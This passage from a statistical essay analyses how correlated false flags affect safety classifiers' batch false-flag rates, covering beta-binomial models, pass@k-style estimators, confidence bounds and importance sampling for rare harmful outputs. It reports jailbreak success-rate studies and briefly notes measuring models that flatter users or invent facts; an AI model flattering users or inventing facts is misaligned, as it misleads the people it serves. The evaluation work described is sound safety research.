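The lower bound holds because a false flag on the first output is enough to flag the whole batch. F equals f if the classifier always flags either all the outputs in a batch or none. The upper bound is the union bound behind the Bonferroni correction. F equals nf if the classifier never flags two outputs in the same batch, which is possible only when nf is at most 1.

At f = 1% and n = 100, F can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so the bounds give almost no information. They are more useful after a Bonferroni correction lowers f to 0.05%. F then lies between 0.05% and 5%, and independent outputs give 4.88%. So when nf is small, independence is close to the worst case. Dependence could raise F by at most 0.12 percentage points here, but it could lower F almost a hundredfold.

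### Independent draws from one prompt

Suppose a tester sends the same prompt to a model 100 times in separate sessions, with fresh random numbers each time. No output can influence another, and the classifier judges each one separately, so the outputs are independent given the prompt. If safe outputs for prompt i are falsely flagged at rate f_i, the probability of at least one false flag in a batch of n safe outputs is exactly 1 − (1 − f_i)^n, even if the outputs look alike.

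Testers don't know a prompt's false-flag rate, f_i, so a false flag on one output is evidence that the classifier handles that prompt badly, which makes a false flag on the next output more likely. If they knew f_i, they would learn nothing about the second output from a false flag on the first. The correlation appears only when they pool prompts that have different rates. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, make the same point about repeated attempts at a reasoning problem.

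The intraclass correlation ρ measures how much the rates differ. Two safe outputs from prompt i both get a false flag with probability f_i². Averaging this over all prompts and subtracting f², where f is now the mean rate, leaves the variance of f_i. Therefore

ρ = Var(f_i) / (f(1 − f)).

If one output is falsely flagged, another output from the same prompt is falsely flagged with probability f + ρ(1 − f). At f = 1% and ρ = 0.1, that probability is 10.9%, instead of the 1% it would be if the outputs were independent.

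Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, estimated how much correlation remains within a single prompt. They used logs of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempting each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Over all problems, the correlation between two attempts was 0.401, nearly all of it because some problems were harder than others. Within a problem, the estimated correlation was about 0.0007. If false flags were as weakly correlated within a prompt, F for a single prompt would fall from 63.4% to about 62% at f = 1% and n = 100.

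The argument also covers attacks that reword the request on each attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each attempt as a fresh draw of the rewording, the model's response and the judge's verdict. The attempts are then independent given the underlying request, which takes the place of the prompt in the argument.

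Some sampling procedures break independence within a prompt. A tester might ask for 100 answers in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers, or branch many outputs from a shared opening. If a judge scores several outputs in one call, one answer can also affect its verdict on the next. In these cases 1 − (1 − f_i)^n may be wrong even for a single prompt.

### Why pooling prompts lowers the rate

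A benchmark reports the average over prompts, so its batch false-flag rate on safe batches is

F = the average of 1 − (1 − f_i)^n over all prompts.

The independence formula uses the average rate f instead. To compare the two, consider the function (1 − x)^n, the probability that a batch with false-flag rate x gets no false flag. For n of 2 or more its graph curves upwards, so it never falls below its tangent at x = f. For every prompt, this means

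(1 − f_i)^n ≥ (1 − f)^n − n(1 − f)^(n−1) × (f_i − f).

Now average both sides over the prompts. The differences f_i − f average to zero, so the last term disappears and

the average of (1 − f_i)^n ≥ (1 − f)^n.

The left side is the share of batches with no false flag. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives F ≤ 1 − (1 − f)^n, with equality only if every prompt has the same rate. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Bay and Yearick use it to show that the share of problems a model solves at least once in n attempts is below the independent value. They also show that moving the rates further apart while keeping the same mean can only widen the gap.

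The expected number of false flags is still nf. At f = 1% and n = 100, the average batch contains one false flag whether or not the prompts differ. But when the prompts differ, more of those flags fall in batches that already have one, where they don't affect the batch verdict. Someone who reads every flagged output will have the same average workload, but the flags will come in larger clumps.

The same proof applies to the aggregate flag rate if f_i is replaced by the prompt's probability of any flag, true or false, but the relevant ρ also changes. A model that readily answers some harmful requests and always refuses others would produce a high ρ for all flags, even with a perfect classifier. To calculate F, a tester needs the ρ of false flags on safe outputs.

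### Prompts that almost always get a flag

Suppose that the false-flag rate per output, f, is 10% for one-tenth of prompts and zero for the rest, so the mean rate is 1%. With 100 outputs per prompt, a prompt in the first group has a 1 − 0.9^100 chance of at least one false flag, which is more than 99.99%. The aggregate rate across all prompts is therefore about 10%, while the independence formula gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

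Sampling more outputs beyond this point does not raise the rate further. It is still 10% at n = 1,000, because nearly every prompt that can get a false flag already has one. Flagged batches of 100 outputs also contain more false flags, with an average of ten compared with about 1.6 if all prompts had f = 1%.

A guarantee that holds on average can hide this concentration. In a benchmark of 200 prompts with F = 5%, ten prompts could get a false flag every time while the other 190 never do, rather than each prompt having a 5% chance of one. Running the benchmark again would then flag the same ten prompts, and a tester could mistake that consistency for evidence of real harm.

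A false-flag rate measured on one output per prompt doesn't show whether false flags are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on some of them. The paper on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers gives a false-positive rate of 26.05% on GPQA chemistry questions. If every question had that rate, 95% of batches of ten safe outputs to the same question would contain at least one false flag. If the classifier instead flagged every output for 26% of the questions and none for the others, 26% of batches would.

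### The beta-binomial model

Real prompts are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. A common alternative is to let the rates f_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, here called u and v. The number of false flags in a batch then has a beta-binomial distribution, with

f = u/(u + v) and ρ = 1/(u + v + 1).

The probability of no flag among n outputs is B(u, v + n)/B(u, v), where B is the beta function. It can also be written as a product, which needs only a spreadsheet:

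P(no flag in n) = v/(u + v) × (v + 1)/(u + v + 1) × … × (v + n − 1)/(u + v + n − 1).

Each factor is the probability that the classifier does not flag the next output, given that it flagged none of the earlier ones. For f = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the parameters are u = 0.09 and v = 8.91, so the first factor is 99%. After 100 outputs without a flag, the chance that the classifier flags the next one has fallen from 1% to 0.08%, because a prompt that produces 100 unflagged outputs probably has a very low flag rate.

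Multiplying the factors gives a batch false-flag rate of about 6.8% for n = 10, 20.5% for n = 100 and 35% for n = 1,000. F passes 50% at nearly 19,000 outputs, compared with 69 when the outputs are independent.

The share of flagged batches grows slowly because some prompts have very low flag rates. Bay and Yearick, like Feng and colleagues, show that for large n the share of unflagged batches shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−u). With u = 0.09, generating ten times as many outputs reduces that share by less than a fifth. If outputs were independent, the share would shrink by a constant factor with each extra output.

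Even a small ρ matters when flags are rare. At f = 1% and n = 100, a ρ of 0.01 lowers F from 63% to 50%, and a ρ of 0.5 lowers it to 5%. A ρ of 0.01 has this much effect because, at this f, it means that the prompts' flag rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, as large as their mean.

In principle, a tester who knew ρ could use a lower threshold than Bonferroni's. For n = 100 and F = 5%, f could be about 0.22% under the model with ρ = 0.1, more than four times the Bonferroni limit. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, sensitivity would rise from 39% to 56%. But this gain depends on ρ at the new threshold and on the rates following a beta distribution. A few prompts with high rates could also still get false flags almost every time.

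There is some evidence that the beta-binomial model fits repeated sampling, at least for correct answers. Yu and colleagues used it to predict how often a majority of 32 attempts at grade-school mathematics problems would be right. For Qwen2.5-7B, the observed figure was 81.9%, while the independence formula predicted 100.0%. The beta-binomial predictions for three language models were within 1.5 percentage points of the observed figures, but they were tested on the same data used for the fit. When Yu and colleagues fitted the beta-binomial model to four attempts per problem on half the problems and tested it on the other half, its error rose to between 3.3 and 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 points for the independence formula.

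A good fit for majority votes doesn't guarantee a good fit for F. A majority vote depends mainly on whether a problem's success rate is above or below one half, but the chance that a batch gets any flag depends on how many prompts have rates close to zero. The beta distribution also assumes that almost every prompt has some chance of a false flag. If the classifier never errs on 90% of prompts, as in the two-group example, the beta distribution will eventually overstate F as n grows.

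### Why the design effect gives the wrong answer

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated observations. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them is less informative than interviewing five strangers. The design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an average. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, here the effective number of outputs:

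n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from adding variances and covariances. The number of flags in a batch is a sum of n terms, each with variance f(1 − f), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different outputs adds a covariance of ρf(1 − f). The total variance is nf(1 − f) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where the bracketed factor is the design effect. At n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the batch's flag rate has the same variance as the flag rate of about 9.2 independent outputs (n_eff). At this ρ, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ = 10, however large n is.

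Bay and Yearick recommend reporting n_eff alongside n. But putting n_eff into the independence formula gives only about 9% (1 − 0.99^9.2), less than half the beta-binomial value of 20.5%.

The substitution fails because the design effect describes the variance of an average, which depends only on pairs of outputs, whereas the probability of no flag depends on all n outputs together. Bay and Yearick say that their formula is exact for the average success rate but not for the chance of at least one success. The substitution also caps F at about 9.6%, even though the beta-binomial rate keeps rising with n.

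The next table shows how little f and ρ determine by themselves. All four prompt populations have a mean false-flag rate of about 1%, and three have nearly the same ρ. The last row shows the mistaken calculation.

| False-flag rates across prompts | ρ | F at n = 10 | F at n = 100 | F at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts at 1% | 0 | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| One prompt in 1,000 at 100%, the rest at 0.9% | 0.10 | 8.7% | 59.5% | Over 99.9% |
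| Beta distribution | 0.10 | 6.8% | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| 10% of prompts at 10%, the rest at 0 | 0.09 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Design effect put into the independence formula | 0.10 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 9.5% |

In the second row, the 0.1% of prompts that always get a flag produce nearly all of the correlation but hardly affect F. The other 99.9% behave almost as the independence formula predicts. A tester who measured only f = 1% and ρ = 0.1 couldn't tell whether F at n = 100 was 10% or 60%.

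Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a more general version of this with only three events. Each has a probability of 50%, and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. With these same figures, the chance that at least one event happens is 73% in one arrangement and 96% in another. Independent events would give 87.5%, so positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee a rate below the independent value. The rate is guaranteed to be below that value for separate draws from a prompt, by the Jensen argument, because their correlation comes entirely from differences between prompts.

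### Blind spots, near-duplicates and low temperature

Flags can be correlated because of a weakness in the classifier or because the model repeats itself.

A shared blind spot is a kind of safe text that the classifier regularly mistakes for harmful text, such as a chemistry lesson or a scene from a crime novel. The outputs may all be at risk of a false flag even if their wording is very different. The blind spot raises f_i for every prompt on the subject, and sampling more varied outputs won't help much if they all stay on that subject.

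A judge's instructions can cause errors across a whole benchmark. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of a judge's prompt, with Claude Sonnet as the judge. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Across six models, changing only the surface wording moved the rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. The experiment doesn't show which wording was right. A tester who uses a single wording can't use ρ to detect errors that its wording causes across prompts, because ρ compares prompts under the same judge.

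Near-duplicate outputs also make classification errors dependent, even if the classifier has no particular weakness on the subject. If the model gives almost the same answer each time, the classifier is in effect judging one text repeatedly. A consistent classifier will repeat its mistakes, so these judgments aren't independent checks on an error. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same items three times at temperature 0 and gave identical scores to 94% of them.

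Separate draws are still independent given the prompt when the model repeats itself, but the repetition affects f_i, the probability that the classifier flags an output for prompt i. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the classifier either always flags it or never does, so f_i is 1 or 0. If it has a few possible answers, f_i is the combined probability of the ones the classifier flags. In the logs that Bay and Yearick studied, 256 attempts at a typical mathematics problem produced only about 13 different final answers.

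If a prompt has 13 possible outputs and a classifier wrongly flags each with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of a false flag can't exceed about 12%, however many times the tester samples the prompt. But the number of distinct texts the classifier scores will usually be larger than the number of distinct answers, because two solutions with the same final answer can be worded quite differently.

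Lowering the temperature produces more near-duplicates. If temperature zero always gave the same text, ρ would be 1 and F would equal f for any batch size. Li and Ni (2026) describe this limiting case in *Measured or Real?*, for benchmark tests with deterministic scoring, where repeating a prompt gives identical answers. They vary the instructions and the order of the answer options instead of repeating the same prompt.

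*The Instability of Safety* found that sampling at temperature zero isn't always fully repeatable. Some prompts therefore have a flag rate between 0 and 1, and a batch usually contains more information than a single output.

A tester who wants less correlated outputs can reword the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave five models eight differently structured prompts for each task and compared the results with eight attempts at the same prompt. The correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, but by only 16% on average. A hard question presumably stays hard in most wordings, and a subject that confuses a safety classifier may also keep confusing it when the prompt is reworded.

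### Outputs chosen to be different

Dependence can also make F higher than the independence formula gives. This can happen when the tester deliberately makes the sample more varied, for instance by sampling 1,000 outputs and keeping the 100 least alike, or by asking the model not to repeat its earlier answers.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in 100 equally likely styles, and the classifier flags every output in one style and none in the others. With 100 separate draws, F is 63.4%, because some styles come up several times and others not at all. If the tester collects one output in each style, the average false-flag rate per output is still 1%, but every batch contains the flagged style, so F is 100% even though the correlation between any two flags is only about −0.01.

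Negative correlation of this kind requires a rule that selects outputs as a group or makes later ones depend on earlier ones. Separate draws can't produce it because, as Bay and Yearick explain, ρ can't be below zero if the order of the outputs doesn't matter and the tester could keep sampling indefinitely. Removing exact duplicates from a finished batch doesn't change F if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, but replacing them with new, distinct outputs can raise F.

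Negative dependence can invalidate the Šidák correction. For F = 5% and n = 100, the Šidák limit is f = 0.0513%. If false flags never coincide, the batch false-flag rate is 100 times that, or 5.13%, which exceeds the permitted 5%. Bonferroni's limit of 0.05% gives exactly 5%. The excess under Šidák is small because the permitted rate is low, and at 5% it never exceeds 0.13 percentage points, however large the batch. If the permitted rate were 50%, the batch rate could reach 69% under Šidák.

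With separate draws from each prompt, Šidák is safe on average over prompts because, by the Jensen argument, differences between prompts can only lower F below the formula's target. Li notes that Šidák is valid only under some forms of positive dependence, and the three-event example shows that positive correlation between every pair isn't enough. Bonferroni requires no such check and is almost as sensitive, so a tester who selects outputs for variety has little reason to use Šidák.

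### Measured correlations

Li measured the correlation between errors at two stages of a security agent. A language model first sorts network traffic into categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the variety of attack. At each stage, it gives a set of labels that should contain the right one 95% of the time, and an error occurs when the set omits the right label. Across six open-weight models and two data sets, the correlation averaged 0.298 and ranged from −0.042 to 0.780.

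The correlations behind this average differed sharply between the two data sets. They were close to zero for all six models on one and between 0.145 and 0.780 on the other. To find out why, Li used a different model for each stage. On the second data set, the correlation barely changed, falling from 0.513 to 0.509. When Li shuffled the data so that the two stages no longer handled the same traffic, it dropped to 0.006. Some traffic was evidently hard for any model. Similarly, a prompt could be hard for several safety classifiers at once, and adding a second classifier would then protect less against false flags than its own error rate suggests.

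Li's figures also show that positive dependence makes joint failures more likely. For two stages that each fail 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.298 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 9.75% to about 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to about 1.7%. One false flag is enough to make the verdict on a safe batch wrong, so correlated false flags make that error less likely. A batch with two harmful outputs passes only if the classifier misses both and flags nothing else, so correlated misses make that error more likely.

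These are errors on two different tasks with the same input, not classifier decisions on several outputs from one prompt. Studies of repeated answers are closer in design, but they measure whether the answers are correct. Bay and Yearick found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on mathematics problems, using 10,000 attempts per problem. Yu and colleagues found values from 0.45 to 0.79 across mathematics, question answering and reading comprehension. The models in these tests were right a fair share of the time, whereas false flags are rare at f = 1%. At that rate, a ρ of 0.5 would mean that one false flag raised the chance of a second from 1% to about 50%, which would require the classifier's errors to be heavily concentrated on a few prompts.

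For safety verdicts, the best evidence comes from attacks. Feng and colleagues found that common jailbreak methods often fit a beta distribution with its first parameter below 1 and its second below 2, which by the formula for ρ implies a correlation above 0.25. In one of their examples, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM on single attempts but a higher aggregate rate by 15 attempts. That can happen when one attack succeeds repeatedly on the same requests and the other succeeds on a wider range of them. Most of this correlation probably reflects real differences in how readily the model answers each request, since the judge's flags include true ones.

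In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between nine chatbots and 30 types of vulnerable user, ran each combination three times, and had one model score the chatbot's behaviour. The intraclass correlation between single runs was 0.75. But the scores ranged from 1 to 10, and turning them into rare flags would probably lower the correlation. Some of the agreement also comes from differences between chatbots, which wouldn't contribute to ρ in a test of one model.

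There seems to be no published measurement of ρ for false safety flags on outputs from the same prompt. Measuring it would require many safe outputs for each of many prompts, with labels reliable enough to separate false flags from true ones. The values for attacks and correct answers may be much too high for a classifier that rarely errs, or about right for one whose errors come from a few subjects. Testers who haven't measured ρ for their own classifier shouldn't use an assumed value to justify a threshold below Bonferroni's. They can instead calibrate on the highest score in each batch, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

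## Estimating the aggregate rate from a limited number of outputs

A tester needs only one stored set of M outputs per prompt to estimate the aggregate flag rate at n = 10, 50 and 100, as long as M is at least as large as the largest n. The tester then counts the number of outputs in each set that the classifier flags, denoted k.

### Reusing stored outputs

The M stored outputs contain C(M, n) possible batches of size n, where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. A batch gets no flag if all its outputs come from the M − k unflagged ones, and there are C(M − k, n) batches of that kind. The share of possible batches with at least one flag is therefore

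1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n).

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used this estimator to measure how often Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved a programming problem at least once in n attempts. The tester computes the estimate for each prompt and then averages over prompts.

Suppose k = 1 of M = 10 stored outputs is flagged and each batch contains n = 5 outputs. Of the 252 possible batches, 126 avoid the flagged output, so the estimated probability that a batch includes it is 0.50. Putting k/M into the independence formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41. This is lower because the formula in effect draws from the stored outputs with replacement, so the same output can appear twice, which leaves fewer chances to include the flagged one.

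When each output has a 10% chance of being flagged, the true aggregate rate is 0.41. The plug-in formula gives this value when k is 1, but across sets of ten outputs, k is 0 in 35% of sets, 1 in 39%, and larger in the rest. Averaged over all sets, the plug-in formula gives 0.35, while the combinatorial estimator gives the correct 0.41.

Chen and colleagues prove that the combinatorial estimator is unbiased for any flag rate. Every batch chosen from the stored outputs consists of n independent draws from the model, so its chance of containing a flag equals the rate the tester wants to estimate, and averaging over batches doesn't change the expected value. The proof requires independent draws from the prompt and a fixed M, but it assumes nothing about how flag rates vary between prompts, so the tester doesn't need a beta-binomial model.

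The binomial coefficients quickly become too large for a computer to handle directly. The ratio is easier to compute as a product of n factors:

(M − k)/M × (M − k − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − k − n + 1)/(M − n + 1).

If fewer than n outputs are unflagged, every batch must contain a flag and the estimate is 1.

Estimates for a single prompt are noisy. One flag among 100 outputs gives an estimate of 10% at n = 10 and 100% at n = 100, and when n equals M, the number of stored outputs, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by storing 200 outputs per problem for values of n up to 100. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) stored up to 10,000 per problem and estimated the whole curve from them. All the points on such a curve come from the same outputs, so it will look smooth even when the estimates are poor.

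A tester has to apply the formula to each prompt separately before averaging the results. A tester who pools the flags from all prompts first estimates the rate for batches that mix outputs from different prompts. In the earlier example, where 10% of prompts had a false-flag rate of 10% and the rest had none, this mistake would give about 63% at n = 100 instead of 10%.

### Confidence intervals

In a benchmark of 200 prompts with 100 outputs each, the number of prompts, rather than the total of 20,000 outputs, usually determines how precise the aggregate rate is. The simplest way to get a confidence interval is to bootstrap over prompts. The tester draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, keeps all the outputs of each prompt together, and recalculates the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the 95% confidence interval.

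In the two-group example, this gives an interval of roughly 6% to 14% around an estimate of 10%. Resampling single outputs from the pooled 20,000 would give about 58% to 68%, which is much too high and too narrow, because pooling discards which prompt each output came from.

Another mistake is to keep the 200 prompts fixed and resample only the outputs within each. Nearly every prompt that got a flag would get one again, so the interval around 10% would have almost no width. That interval is suitable if the tester cares only about these 200 prompts. It doesn't account for the chance that another 200 prompts from the same source might include 14 or 28 troublesome ones instead of 20.

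More outputs per prompt can't remove this uncertainty. If the aggregate rate is 40% and prompts tend to get a flag either almost always or almost never, the standard error with 200 prompts is about 3.5 percentage points, however large M is. Feng and colleagues find a similar pattern when they fit a beta distribution: the variance of the parameter estimates falls in inverse proportion to the number of prompts. In their simulation with 159 prompts, the estimates from 50 attempts per prompt had almost exactly the same spread as those from 1,000.

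When the total number of outputs is fixed, adding prompts is therefore usually better than adding outputs per prompt, once M is large enough for the intended n. In the two-group example at n = 100, 200 prompts with 100 outputs each give a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 points for 100 prompts with 200 outputs each.

If the benchmark contains several rewordings of each request, the tester should resample whole requests, because 25 versions of one request carry less information than 25 different requests.

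The bootstrap fails when the classifier flags nothing at all. Every resample then contains no flags, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a tester draws 100 outputs from one prompt and the classifier flags none. If the flag rate per output were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% at p = 2.95%, so a 95% upper bound on the flag rate is about 3%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of outputs.)

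A flag rate of 3% per output still allows a high aggregate rate. At the bound, the chance of at least one flag is 26% in a batch of 10 and 95% in a batch of 100. In general, M clean outputs leave an upper bound on the aggregate rate of

1 − 0.05^(n/M).

| Clean outputs from one prompt | Upper bound per output | Aggregate rate still possible at n = 10 | At n = 100 | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
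| 100 | 2.95% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.95% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.30% | 2.95% | 26% |

When n equals M, the upper bound on the aggregate rate is 95% whatever the size of the batch, so one clean batch is very weak evidence that the next batch of the same size will be clean. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt's aggregate rate at n = 100 is at most 5%, a tester would need about 5,840 outputs without a flag.

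Published bounds can differ slightly because some are two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 that allows a 2.5% error probability on each side. For 100 clean outputs, its upper limit is 3.6%. One-sided and two-sided bounds both assume that the tester fixed the number of outputs in advance. Sampling until the first flag requires a different calculation.

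A result with no flags over many prompts is much more informative about the benchmark average. Suppose 200 prompts, drawn independently from a larger population, each produce 100 outputs without a flag. Each batch of 100 is one independent trial, and 200 trials without a flag give an upper bound of 1.5% on the aggregate rate at n = 100. This is consistent with the 95% in the table, which applies to one particular prompt. Some prompts in the population could still have very high rates if they are rare enough for a sample of 200 to miss them.

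Jensen's inequality extends the bound to larger batches. The share of 1,000-output batches with no flags is at least the tenth power of the share of 100-output batches with no flags. Here that is 0.985^10, or about 86%, so the aggregate rate at n = 1,000 is at most about 14%, no matter how the flag rates vary between prompts.

All these bounds apply to the flag rate, and the harmful share h can be higher. The strict threshold from the earlier example catches only 39% of harmful outputs, so a flag rate of up to 2.95% is compatible with an h of up to 7.6%.

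### Ten thousand outputs per request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled enough outputs to show how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they drew 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 and one "greedy" output at temperature 0.

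Angell and colleagues rated every output with a small model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT scoring. The model gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted outputs at 0.75 or above as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful-judged greedy output | Requests with at least one among 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
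| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the greedy test found harmful-judged outputs on one request out of 313, while the larger sample found them on 56. The ranking of models also depended on n, the number of outputs per request. Llama-3.1-8B at first had harmful-judged outputs on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but on more after 1,000 outputs per request.

The two columns differ in temperature as well as sample size, so repeated sampling may not explain the whole gap. However, for all five models, the share of requests with at least one output judged harmful also kept rising as the number of outputs at temperature 1 increased.

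False flags could account for some of the rise, since even a very small f can have a large effect at n = 10,000. If the judge had the same f for every model and request, the Olmo result would limit false flags to about 18% of requests, so they couldn't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But f may well differ between models, as it did for the judges that often mistook Claude 2.1's safe behaviour for harm.

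### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 outputs per request takes a lot of compute and still gives poor estimates of rare harm. If a model answers a request harmfully with probability 1 in 10,000, samples of 10,000 outputs contain one harmful output on average, but more than a third contain none.

Importance sampling takes the outputs from a different model, called the proposal model, which is more likely to produce harm. It then corrects for the difference. Each harmful output x counts with the weight

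p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the tested model would produce exactly that output, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model would. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful outputs, divided by the total number of outputs drawn from the proposal model.

Suppose the only harmful output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the tested model and 1 in 10 under the proposal model. Its weight is 1/1,000. A sample of 500 from the proposal model contains it about 50 times, so the estimate is about 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. A sample of 500 from the tested model would miss it 95% of the time.

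Real models have an enormous number of possible harmful outputs, and the weights differ widely. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the tested model can. It can still be unreliable if the proposal model rarely produces a kind of harm that the tested model is prone to. Most samples would miss that kind, making the estimate too low, while an occasional sample would include one example with a huge weight, making it too high. Angell and colleagues chose their proposal model from a range of candidates to keep this variance low.

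They report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. On StrongREJECT, they compared 1,000 outputs per request from the proposal model with 10,000 from the tested model, and most estimates agreed closely. They also tested two models on leading questions, measuring how often the models flattered the user or invented facts. Importance sampling did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarer behaviour.

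However, the comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found nothing harmful in 10,000 outputs, because there was no estimate to compare with. For Olmo-3-7B, that excludes 82% of the requests. The remaining direct estimates are also imprecise when harm is rare. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison therefore supports the claimed saving down to probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but not for much smaller ones, such as the 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues report for one request to Phi-4.

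To get an aggregate rate, a tester would put each request's estimated probability into 1 − (1 − p)^n and average the results. This is again a plug-in formula, so noise in the estimates still biases the rate downwards, though less than before if the estimates are more precise. The method as published also requires the tested model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

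Angell and colleagues used their lower-compute estimates to study how the wording of a request affects the probability of harm. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. They then checked the result by direct sampling on 100 requests, with 100 outputs each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one output judged harmful for 11% of the requests in their original wording, and for 61% in the rewording with the highest estimate. A precise rate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another wording of the same request.

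### Extrapolating to larger batches

The combinatorial estimator works only up to n = M. Estimating the rate for batches larger than any the tester has drawn requires an assumption about the unflagged prompts. A prompt with a flag rate of 1 in 2,000 has a 95% chance of producing no flags in 100 outputs, so it usually can't be distinguished from a prompt with a rate of zero. In 1,000 outputs, however, it has a 39% chance of at least one flag, while a prompt with a rate of zero still has no chance of one.

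The plug-in formula treats both as zero. That is why it does badly here. Feng and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the flag counts and use its first parameter, u, to extend the curve. If A is the aggregate rate at M outputs, their preferred estimate for a larger n is

1 − (1 − A) × (M/n)^u.

For example, if A = 60% at M = 100 and u = 0.3, increasing the number of outputs tenfold to n = 1,000 would reduce the unflagged share from 40% to about 20%, so the aggregate rate would be about 80%.

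Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts. Over the twelve combinations, the beta method's average error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was about 6. The plug-in formula's average error was 12.04 points. It never overestimated the rate, and it underestimated it by up to 22.6 points. With only 40 requests, the beta method's average error rose to 2.9 points.

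These results are good, but they come from a tenfold extrapolation in tests where the final rates were all above 70%. They are weaker evidence that the extrapolation works for false flags on a well-behaved model, where most prompts may have no flags at M = 100 and the fitted u depends on the few that do.

Brown and colleagues fitted a different curve, in which the logarithm of the share of solved problems follows a power law in the number of attempts. It described most, but not all, of their mathematics and programming results well. Their programming-contest results show how hard it is to extrapolate from few or no successes. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none in 10,000 attempts, which left no successes to fit a curve to.

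### Extrapolating to more prompts

A deployed model usually receives a vast number of different prompts and answers each once, so a developer may want to extrapolate to more prompts instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a much smaller test set to forecast the probability of harm for the worst prompt in a large deployment.

Jones and colleagues first estimate p, the probability that an output shows the unwanted behaviour, for each test prompt. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory describes the largest values in large samples. For a broad class of distributions, it implies that once the score is high enough, the logarithm of the share of prompts above that score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher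 scores.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The exponent is multiplied by two-thirds when prompts become ten times rarer, and the straight line implies the same factor at each further step. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a p of at least 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would have a p of at least 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one output each would probably have found nothing, yet some prompts in a large deployment would produce harm about once in 60 attempts.

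To validate the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which assumed normally distributed scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

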